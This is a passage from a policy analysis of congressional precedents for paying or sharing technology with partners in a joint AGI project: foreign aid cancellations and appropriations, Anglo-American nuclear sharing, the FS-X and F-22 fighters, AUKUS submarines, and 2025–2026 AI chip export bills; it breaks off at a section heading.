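Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion in aid before it expired. In *Department of State, et al. v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition, et al* (2025), the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the portion Trump wanted to cancel, $4 billion. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that the 1974 law bars private groups from suing to enforce spending laws, and it gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025). The emergency order did not finally settle the law, but if courts follow its reasoning, an AGI partner that was not paid might have no way to enforce payment in an American court.

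The two cancellations of 2025 came to about $12.8 billion, more than a fifth of what Congress had originally approved for the State Department and foreign programs that year. If a partner in the worked example lost a fifth of every payment, a promise of 10 would still be worth 8 to it, and it would accept. But the cuts fell heavily on some programs and spared others, and a partner could not know in advance whether its own payments would be heavily cut or spared.

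Congress has so far not stopped these last-minute cancellations. In August 2026, senators from both parties agreed on a temporary spending bill that left out limits on them (Roll Call, *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule*, 2026). The following month, Trump used the maneuver again to cancel almost $1 billion (CBS News, *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*, 2026). The affected programs included debt relief for foreign countries (Parks, *Trump takes aim at DEI and noncitizen programs*, 2026).

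### What Congress chose to fund in 2026 and 2027

When Congress has written the budget itself, it has provided much more than Trump wanted. For fiscal year 2026, he requested $31.1 billion for the State Department and foreign programs and proposed canceling another $22.3 billion from earlier years. Congress provided $50.1 billion. The House passed its version by 341 votes to 79, with 188 Republicans and 153 Democrats in favor, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 14, 2026* (2026). The bill also funded other agencies, so the vote doesn't measure support for aid alone, but most House Republicans voted for far more spending abroad than their own party's president had requested.

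The two parties described the result differently. The House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary from the Republican majority, calls it a 16 percent cut. The Congressional Research Service calculated a cut of 3.5 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the July 2025 cancellations, which the Republicans counted as part of the cut and the researchers had already subtracted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Fiscal Year 2026* emphasizes that the law provides $19 billion more than Trump requested and rejects his "decimation" of foreign assistance. Legislators who wanted to cut aid and those who wanted to save it could therefore vote for the same bill and both claim success. A transfer to partners in an AGI project might need similar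 ambiguity to pass.

The White House can also decline to use money that Congress provides. Congress had included $2.5 billion in emergency funds in the 2025 budget, available only if the president agreed that there was an emergency. He did not agree, according to *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* by USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for such spending.

Trump asked for $35.5 billion for 2027, somewhat more than the year before. The House approved $47.4 billion in July 2026, but this time by only 217 votes to 209. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026) reported that Democrats objected to cuts in global health and humanitarian programs, and that Republican leaders had attached an unrelated voter identification bill to end a dispute within their party. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its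 own bill, which provided $4.6 billion more for global health than Trump had requested and continued security assistance for Taiwan and Ukraine. Congress has not yet agreed on a final version, and a temporary law keeps most spending near 2026 levels until December 11, 2026.

The House bill treats some kinds of transfer very differently from others. The table gives the Congressional Research Service's figures in billions of dollars. The total also includes embassies and other State Department costs.

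| Purpose | Enacted for 2026 | Trump's request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for foreign militaries to buy weapons and training | 6.16 | 5.25 | 6.75 |
| Global health | 9.42 | 5.12 | 8.88 |
| International humanitarian assistance | 5.40 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Dues to international organizations and UN peacekeeping | 2.62 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Development banks and other multilateral funds | 1.87 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
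| Total after cancellations | 50.07 | 35.51 | 47.37 |

The House raised military grants above both the previous year's level and the president's request. It gave development banks and similar funds even less than he had requested. Money for allies' armed forces is evidently easier to approve than money for institutions the United States does not control. A payment into a common fund run by an AGI project's governing board could look more like the second kind, though Congress might see it differently if Washington controlled the board.

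The House also allowed only up to $1.5 billion of the $5 billion Trump wanted for the America First Opportunity Fund, which he could spend as he liked. Democrats called even that a slush fund. A president negotiating with AGI partners would find such an account useful because he could adjust his offers without returning to Congress. Congress would probably keep it small for the same reason.

Votes on individual recipients support the same conclusion. During the debate on the 2027 bill, the House rejected an amendment to end aid to Jordan by 421 votes to 6 and one to end aid to Israel by 314 to 104. It also rejected a ban on funding for the United Nations by 291 to 136, although the bill already left out money for the UN's regular budget. Established allies therefore have strong protection in Congress, though about a quarter of those voting voted to end aid even to Israel. The House also agreed,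 without a recorded vote, to withhold all funds from Nigeria until the State Department certifies that the country is acting against violence. A partner could expect similar conditions on an AGI payment, and a later administration could refuse to certify that the partner had met them.

### How large a payment could pass

On this record, an ordinary foreign affairs bill could include only a modest payment to AGI partners. The House bill's military grant to Israel, a country with unusually strong support in Congress, is $3.3 billion a year. If a joint project's computing clusters cost $500 billion and Congress agreed to pay for a partner's 5 percent share, the payment would be $25 billion, more than half of what the House approved for the State Department and all foreign programs in 2027. Few legislators would accept such a payment if they had to cut disease prevention or military aid to fund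 it.

Someone who thinks AGI is vital to national security would reply that foreign aid is the wrong comparison. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a defense bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, and $25 billion would be a little over 2 percent of that. Legislators who believed that China might build AGI first, or that an unsafe project abroad could cause a catastrophe, would compare the payment with the cost of a disaster, and might then vote as Congress did in 1948.

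Congress's April 2024 vote on Ukraine supports part of this argument. Congress approved about $95 billion in emergency spending, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and American partners in Asia. The House passed the Ukraine portion, worth about $61 billion, by 311 votes to 112. Much of that money went to American factories to replace weapons the United States had given away or to make new ones, and the House turned most of the economic support into a loan that the president could forgive. So Congress can still approve transfers many times larger than its regular grants when it sees a threat and the money helps American industry.

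But the vote came six months after President Biden had asked for the money, and Ukraine's army ran short of shells while it waited. More House Republicans voted against the Ukraine bill than for it. The willingness to pay also faded. According to the Congressional Research Service, by October 2026 Trump had not requested emergency money for foreign programs in the 2026 budget, and Congress had not provided any. An AGI project that depended on emergency votes might receive one large payment and then nothing for years.

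Cash for the likely partners would also be harder to justify than aid to postwar Europe. In 1948 millions of Europeans were short of food and fuel, and the recipients could not have paid for the goods. Japan, Britain and the Netherlands are rich. Trump's budget for 2027 already calls for foreign partners to "contribute their fair share", in the words of the White House, and many voters would ask why rich countries should receive money instead of contributing it. Belfield expects allies to help pay for the computing clusters, an arrangement that would be much easier to defend in Congress. A cash transfer seems most plausible for a partner that is in danger or supplies something essential. Taiwan meets both conditions, though it is also rich.

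A threat from AGI may also be less visible to legislators than the coup in Czechoslovakia was, because much of the evidence about a rival's AI program would be secret or disputed. An alarming incident could quickly make the threat clear, but partners deciding whether to close their own programs could not count on one.

Truman proposed the Marshall Plan and was still president when it ended, so it never depended on a president who opposed it. An AGI project may lack this advantage, because payments spread over ten years would continue after the president who signed the agreement had left office. The events of 2025 suggest that a successor who disliked the agreement could withhold some of the money even if Congress kept voting for it.

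## Nuclear, aircraft and submarine technology for allies

Rich allies need American money less than they need technology they cannot easily get elsewhere. Congress has several times had to decide whether to share such technology with governments it trusted. The four cases below are the closest precedents for giving AGI partners model weights or trade secrets. They are well known because people fought over them, so they may make Congress look stricter than it is about routine transfers.

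### Nuclear secrets and Britain

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined their countries' work on an atomic bomb. British scientists joined the American laboratories, and each government promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what it would get from any commercial uses after the war, as the State Department official Arneson noted in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat. They kept both agreements secret from Congress.

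Congress therefore wrote the first law on atomic energy without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. But in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police soon arrested one of its sources, the physicist Alan Nunn May. Conservatives in Congress rewrote the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, that August. It allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data. Its restrictions covered civilian as well as military information and applied to Britain as to every other country.

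In 1952 McMahon told Churchill, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act", according to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. He was referring to the Quebec Agreement, which let Britain veto American use of the bomb, though he may have said this to flatter Churchill. Senator Vandenberg and a colleague were furious about the veto when they learned of it in 1947. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and much of its claim to uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for a limited exchange of information.

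By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb, which it first tested in October 1952. The British and American governments had discussed closer cooperation after the first Soviet test in 1949, but the talks collapsed in early 1950 when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British program who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Congress loosened the law only slightly in 1951 and 1954.

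The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had long considered the act a mistake, promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to amend it. According to the historian John Baylis, many American scientists, officials and politicians agreed with Eisenhower and worked with the British to change the act. Baylis relies here on what British officials told him in confidence, and they may have exaggerated their side's influence.

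In July 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain was the one ally that qualified. It had waited twelve years for Congress to reopen the exchange, and by then it had tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1957, and could build the weapons without American help. Congress also gave itself time to reject any military agreement before it took effect. The United States and Britain signed theirs the day after the change became law, and Britain soon received warhead designs and a submarine reactor.

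### The FS-X fighter and Japan

In the mid-1980s Japan planned to build a new fighter by itself. The Reagan administration persuaded it to develop one from the American F-16 instead, and the two governments signed an agreement on the plane, called the FS-X, in November 1988. Japan would pay for the project, which press reports valued at $6 billion to $8 billion. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would work with General Dynamics, which built the F-16.

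Many members of Congress feared that Japan would use what it learned to compete with American makers of commercial aircraft. Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, reviewed the deal and announced a revised version in April 1989 that gave American companies about 40 percent of the production work and protected some of the F-16's software. Critics were still not satisfied, and Representative Mel Levine of California argued that even a Japanese fighter built without American involvement would do less harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter*.

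The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the FSX deal 9 to 8 after a secret briefing on Japanese involvement in a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Narrowly Supports FSX Proposal*. In the full Senate, Alan Dixon of Illinois joked that "the S in FSX stands for sucker", as quoted in Time's *Finding It Hard To Share*. On May 16 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against blocking the project, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

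The same day, senators voted 72 to 27 for conditions proposed by Robert Byrd. The conditions would have barred Japan from receiving the most sensitive engine technology, including the parts that withstand the greatest heat, and would have written the 40 percent share into law. Japan's defense minister said he was shocked and hoped Bush would veto any changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Voices Shock Over Efforts to Change FSX Pact*.

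The House passed the Senate's text by 241 to 168, and Bush vetoed it. In his veto message (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989), he called the resolution unnecessary and its binding provisions unconstitutional. The Senate's vote to override him in September, 66 to 34, fell one short of two-thirds (Voteview). The override was further from succeeding than that vote suggests, because it also needed two-thirds of the House, where 241 votes would have been about 30 too few.

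Congress's objections led Bush to renegotiate the deal, but Congress did not block it or impose conditions of its own. Japan received much of the F-16's design but not the source code for its flight controls, so Japanese engineers had to write their own. The plane, by then called the F-2, entered service in 2000, late and at several times the cost of an F-16. Japan bought 94, far fewer than planned.

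### The F-22, which no ally received

In 1998, Congress barred the government from spending money to approve the sale of the F-22 stealth fighter to any foreign country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* reports that the 26-word ban, named after Representative David Obey of Wisconsin, appeared in every annual defense spending law for the next decade. Japan asked about buying the plane, then the most advanced fighter in the world, while the ban was in force. Australia and Israel were also interested, but no president promised the F-22 to a foreign government.

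The House tried to repeal the ban in 2006, but the final text agreed by the two chambers kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009). Supporters of repeal tried again in 2009, when production was about to end. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, employed 3,351 people on the F-22 in Georgia, Texas and California, and its suppliers employed perhaps 25,000 more. Japan was reportedly willing to pay for an export version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun*.

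There were also strong arguments against selling the F-22 to Japan. Members of Japan's military had leaked secret data about Aegis, an American naval weapon system, in 2002. South Korea was uneasy about Japan getting the plane and had suggested that it might want some too. *On F-22s for Japan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force's chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, said the plane's designers had not prepared it for export and that removing its secrets would be expensive.

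Congress let the Pentagon study an export version of the F-22 but kept the ban on foreign sales. Lockheed delivered the last F-22 to the US Air Force in 2012. By then Japan had ordered the less restricted F-35, which the United States had developed with several allies. Because the ban covered all foreign buyers and lifting it would have taken a new law, opponents of selling the F-22 to Japan never needed a majority to block that sale.

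### Submarines and other technology under AUKUS

Until 2021, Britain was the only country with which the United States had shared its naval reactor technology. The United States reportedly refused requests from France, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). In September 2021, the leaders of Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology together. Under a 2023 plan, the United States would sell Australia three to five Virginia-class attack submarines and help it build others to a British-Australian design.

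President Biden needed a new law for the submarine sale because the Navy cannot transfer large or recent warships without specific authorization from Congress. In July 2023, 25 Republican senators warned him that the sale would weaken the American fleet unless he spent more on shipyards. He asked for $3.4 billion for the shipyards in October, and Congress authorized the sale in December.

The law, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, allows the president to sell Australia two submarines from the Navy's fleet and one more. A fourth would require another law. At least 270 days before each transfer, the president must certify that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities, that Australia has provided enough money and that Australia can operate the vessel. In return for these conditions, Congress exempted the three sales from the usual arms-sale review. The first sale is due in fiscal year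 2032, so the president elected in 2028 will probably have to make the first certification.

The president may find it hard to make the required certification honestly. American shipyards have built only 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year since 2022, but the Navy says it needs 2.33 a year to clear its backlog and replace those it sells to Australia. It had 49 attack submarines at the start of fiscal year 2026, compared with a goal of 66. In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office said that the sales could reduce the attack submarine force through 2060. Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, replied, "They are wrong", according to Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026).

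The third submarine was going to be new, but in May 2026 the governments agreed on a used one, like the first two. Marles said this would make the fleet simpler to operate (Kent, 2026, *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*). The change also lets the US Navy keep a new submarine. If the replacement has as much life left as the first two (18 to 27 years, against 33 for a new one), Australia loses 6 to 15 years of use.

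Australia has so far received training and, since January 2025, the legal right to obtain reactor technology. It has paid the United States about $2 billion, which it reportedly cannot get back. *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the American submarine USS Colorado will be the first to rotate through a base in Western Australia. These rotations should begin in 2027, but the submarines will remain under American command.

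In 2025 the Pentagon, rather than Congress, put the deal in doubt by starting a review of it. Members of Congress urged President Trump to keep the deal (Zhang 2025, *Lawmakers exhort Trump*). He endorsed it that October, and the Pentagon followed in December. An Australian newspaper reported that officials had to rewrite the first version of the review to match Trump's enthusiasm. The deal has survived because Trump supports it, but the doubts inside the Pentagon may outlast his presidency.

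Transfers of technical knowledge have moved faster than transfers of submarines. The 2023 defense law also required the president to exempt Australia and Britain from most arms-export licenses once he certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department told Congress that they were comparable in August 2024, less than eight months after the law passed, and published a temporary rule within days. It issued the final rule in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

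The exemption excludes some items, which the State Department (2024) listed when it published the temporary rule. For those items, Congress asked for license decisions within 30 days when the export is related to an agreement between governments and within 45 days otherwise. It also told the State Department to work out in advance what technology it could release to Australia, Britain and Canada in several fields, including artificial intelligence. Congress was therefore willing to speed up decisions about military AI for three close allies, although it did not promise them any particular system.

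### What moved the limit

Fear of a rival helped Britain in 1958 and Australia in 2023, but it was not always enough. The Soviet bomb of 1949 gave Washington a reason to work more closely with Britain, but Fuchs's confession then outweighed that reason. Japan cited China's growing air force when it asked for the F-22 but did not get it.

Spies and leaks could make Congress more restrictive within weeks, and the damage could last for years. Of these examples, the dispute with Canada was resolved the fastest. Canada has long been able to import some American defense goods without a license. The State Department narrowed this privilege in April 1999 because of unauthorized exports, and expanded it again in 2001 after Canada agreed to tighten its controls. Canada could fix the problem by changing its rules. A leak of model weights would be more like the British case, in which Britain could not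 undo what Fuchs had told the Soviet Union, because a partner that improved its security after a leak would still not recover the copy.

American jobs had less influence than one might expect. The F-22 supported tens of thousands of them, but its production still ended and it never received an export license. In a statement in the American Presidency Project, the Bush administration promised that the FS-X would create substantial work for American companies at no cost to taxpayers. But Richard Gephardt, who represented part of St. Louis, where General Dynamics had its headquarters, was one of the deal's leading opponents. Most of the work would have gone to Fort Worth, Texas, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Panel Narrowly Backs U.S.-Japan FSX Fighter Deal*. Under AUKUS, Australia is helping to pay for the shipyards that build American submarines, which also addresses the Navy's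 complaint that it has too few. That may persuade legislators with no shipyard in their districts.

An ally's own capability had mixed effects. Congress shared weapon designs with Britain only once Britain could make hydrogen bombs, because by then there was less to give away and so less reason to refuse. In the worked example, if a partner's progress halves the legislator's λ from 7 to 3.5, the transfer ceiling rises from 5 to 10. If the same progress raises the partner's outside option from 10 to 14, the partner now needs a transfer of at least 9. That is below the new ceiling, so a deal is still possible, on much better terms for the partner. A country that expected Congress to apply the 1958 rule to AI would therefore have a reason to build up its own program before joining, which projects like MAGIC are meant to prevent. Japan's skill had the opposite effect in 1989, because critics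 worried about what a strong competitor could do with American technology. Australia was promised submarines despite having almost no nuclear industry.

Secrecy clearly harmed Roosevelt's promise, even if McMahon exaggerated. Legislators who did not know about the promise could not weigh it against their fear of spies, and those who found out later felt deceived. Biden announced the submarine plan publicly and then asked for a law. Members of Congress defended the plan when the Pentagon had doubts, probably partly because they had already voted for it. But the two promises also differed in almost every other way, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of a threatening rival or a paying ally.

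### How close the cases come to AGI

None of these technologies behaves quite like an AI model. The comparisons below are inferences.

| Case | Closest transfer in an AGI project | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrets | Model weights and training methods | Britain still had to build the weapons; a partner with weights and enough chips could run the system at once |
| FS-X | Technical knowledge shared while building a system together | Japan needed more than a decade to turn the knowledge into planes |
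| F-22 | A finished system that only the United States uses | A fighter needs parts and maintenance from its maker |
| AUKUS submarines | Scarce chips | Each submarine sold leaves the US Navy with one fewer; copying weights takes nothing from the owner |

The nuclear case is the most relevant to model weights, because a country cannot take back weapon design knowledge or weights once it has shared them. Congress approved the transfer of weapon design knowledge to one ally, after a long delay, when that ally already knew much of what it would receive. This precedent is discouraging for a partner that wants weights because it cannot train a comparable model.

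Planes and submarines are easier to control after a sale than AGI model weights, because they need spare parts. The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution and stopped supplying parts after it. Iran kept some of them flying for decades, but with great difficulty. Model weights do not wear out, although they need chips to run on and may soon be outdated. Even an outdated AGI model could be dangerous, and it might help its new owner build a better one.

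The F-22 and F-35 suggest that a project could avoid some of these objections by planning from the start to make a version for partners without the capabilities that Congress most wants to protect. It was expensive to remove secrets from a finished fighter, and trying to remove dangerous abilities from a finished model might not work reliably. A partner would also want to know how much weaker its version was, as Japan surely would have with an export F-22.

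The submarine debate includes a rough equivalent of hosted access. The Congressional Research Service describes an alternative in which the United States would build up to eight extra submarines, keep them in its own navy and operate them from Australia, while Australia would spend its money on other weapons, such as missiles and drones. The AI OVERWATCH Act similarly eases some exports when an American company keeps control of the chips, as Khawam explains.

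Supporters of the submarine sale argue that China would have to plan for a second government able to send submarines into battle, an advantage that would be lost if the United States commanded them all. Under US command, Australia would also have to trust a future president to keep the submarines there in a crisis, much as an AGI partner would have to trust a future president not to cut off hosted access.

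## AI chips and models before Congress

Congress has never voted on whether to give an ally an advanced AI model, but since 2025 it has worked on several bills about the chips that run such models. Although most of the debate has been about China, the bills also contain rules for friendly countries. Those rules are the best available evidence of how Congress would treat AI transfers to partners.

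On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott (R-SC) endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defense bill

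In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the act in its version of the fiscal year 2026 defense bill, which it passed in October by 77 votes to 20. The White House and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lobbied against the act, and Congress left it out of the final bill, as Khawam recounts. The Senate passed the final bill in December, again by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025).

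Neither vote measures support for the GAIN AI Act, because few senators would reject a whole defense bill over one provision. Congress was still interested in restricting China, since the final bill kept new limits on American investment there.

That same month Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department capped these exports at half of each chip's American sales. Khawam writes that China could still have bought nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to make that year.

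Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had by then introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over such sales. His committee approved it on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. On April 30 Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version with two more senators from each party, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

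Two other bills advanced alongside it. The Chip Security Act would make companies track AI chips they send abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By mid-July all three were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. But Democrats voted that week against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. In late September the defense bill was still stalled, and senators did not expect to advance it until after the November elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The House had passed its own defense bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

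| Bill | What it would do | Votes so far | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American customers ahead of buyers in China and other countries of concern | Senate, 77 to 20, as part of the defense bill (October 2025) | Left out of the final bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to countries of concern and let Congress review others | House committee, 42 to 2 (January 2026) | Leaders have agreed to add it to the defense bill |
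| Chip Security Act | Track AI chips shipped abroad | House committee, 42 to 0 (March 2026) | Same |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | House committee approved a version | Same |

In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

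Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits the scandal with reviving the bills. The scandal probably helped, since Scott announced his support on the day of the hearing and many Republicans had begun promising tighter controls in November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. But all three bills were in the Senate package four months before the scandal, so it more likely won over a last gatekeeper than created the majority.

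Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 percent. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending and the money for the war. Trump did veto a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

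The annual defense bill is also an attractive route for an AGI project, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But the GAIN AI Act, which the White House's opponents supported, was in the Senate's bill in October and had been removed by December. A partner relying on a similar provision for its chips could lose them in a private negotiation, without a recorded vote against the provision.

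### Which chips the OVERWATCH Act would ban

The January version, which Khawam describes in detail, sorts chips mainly by processing power, processing power relative to the chip's size, and how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. When a company wants to send a chip to a country of concern, the Commerce Department would take the following steps.

1. **It would check who the buyer is.** The countries of concern are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, along with any others that the secretary of state designates from a list of countries under American arms restrictions. The House bill that Mast introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2025 also looks at where a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company are. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia.
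2. **It would refuse a license for the most powerful chips.** This group includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the department could not make exceptions. The refusal also covers any less powerful chip that reaches the H200's category and first went on sale after January 1, 2026.
3. **It would send other advanced chips to Congress for review.** These include the H200 and a rival chip from AMD, the MI325X. The department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a license, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could then pass a joint resolution of disapproval, as it can for arms sales.

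The date in the second step addresses a workaround Nvidia had already used when it designed the H20 to fall just below an earlier limit on exports to China. Under the January version, exports to China of a new chip with the same performance as the H200 would be banned, although H200 exports could still go to Congress for review.

The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a plan for staying ahead of China in AI. The performance limits would stay in place for at least 24 months after that, with changes allowed only after consultation with Congress and a finding that they would not harm national security. In amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026), Mast tied the performance measures to the Commerce Department's rules as they stood on January 1, 2026, so the department could not weaken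 the law by changing how it calculates a chip's performance.

The Senate package has since weakened the terms somewhat, shortening the ban on the best chips from two years to at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, gives the most detailed account of the terms in early December. Congress would keep its 30 days to review other chips. A provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick would also address Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.

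The ban would limit a president much more than the review would. Judging by the record on arms sales, a president determined to sell H200s could probably do it. To sell Blackwells during the ban, he would need Congress to pass a new law, just as supporters of exporting the F-22 needed one. Once the ban expired, opponents of a sale would again be the ones who needed to pass a law.

### What the bills would mean for allies

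The OVERWATCH Act would make it easier to send chips to friendly countries. An American cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle could apply to become a "trusted United States person". If it met security and ownership standards, it could send chips to its own data centers in countries outside the restricted group without some of the licenses it now needs, but it would have to keep owning and controlling the chips. The Commerce Department would also have to consider opening the program to companies from allied countries.

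In an AGI project, this would be hosted access with the chips on the partner's territory. That would give the partner some protection, because it could seize the building in a dispute, but the chips might not be much use without the provider's software and support.

Both parties have proposed this combination of stricter rules for rivals and easier ones for friends. In December 2025 House Democrats introduced the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would restrict exports to countries of concern and make it easier to transfer chips to approved Americans abroad. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the Republican bill for combining oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces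 AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

The vote of 42 to 2 is weak evidence that Congress favors sharing AI technology with allies, though the restrictions on China don't show that it opposes all sharing. Members were voting mainly on China, and some may hardly have noticed the provision on cloud companies. That provision would also cost the government almost nothing, because customers would pay for the computing. None of these bills would subsidize a partner's chips or let the partner buy them below the market price.

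The insistence on American ownership suggests how Congress might treat different transfers to the same partner. In the worked example, suppose a senator counts each unit of hosted access at 1.5 because an American company can cut it off, but counts each unit of chips that the partner owns at 3.5. She would approve up to 23 units of hosted access but only 10 units of chips. Even if the partner valued hosted access at half its face value because it could lose that access, the 23 units would be worth 11.5 to the partner, slightly more than the 10 units of chips. These weights are invented, and a partner that expected to lose access in a crisis could discount it much further.

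Hosted access also has opponents in Congress. Scott told the December hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In January 2026 the House had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict remote use of controlled chips as it restricts their export. An AGI partner would probably have to show Congress who was using the computers as well as who owned them.

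The Chip Security Act would affect friendly countries more directly. The Senate version, by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require advanced chips to be able to report their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if a chip ended up somewhere else or someone tampered with it. By December, according to Faisal, the terms allowed companies to monitor their inventories instead. Related text filed with the House Rules Committee in June would have officials study the costs of different methods, consult industry and recommend effective, affordable ones.

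Smugglers often move chips through third countries, so a tracking rule that exempted allies would leave an obvious gap. But a government that pays for chips may dislike letting a foreign power monitor them. In September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council told congressional leaders that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". That argument is plausible for a partner that already worries about depending on Washington, though companies also have a commercial interest in making it, since tracking adds costs and could lose them customers.

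Nvidia has begun to accept some tracking. On November 30 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. If the tracking works, it could make sending chips to a partner easier to approve. But a company's policy is easier to reverse than a law, and Nvidia announced this one just before Huang had to face Congress.

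The MATCH Act would direct the Commerce and State departments to get allied governments to stop their companies from selling certain chipmaking equipment to companies in rival countries. Its Senate sponsors are Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their rules. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands would instead need American permission to service them.

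The Dutch government, whose cooperation an AGI project would probably need, has objected to the bill. Congress seems willing to give allies easier access to American chips, but it expects them to give up sales to China in return. A legislator might see this as a fair exchange, but an ally might see it as giving up sales for access it already has, and its parliament could reject the deal.

### Who lobbied, and when they won

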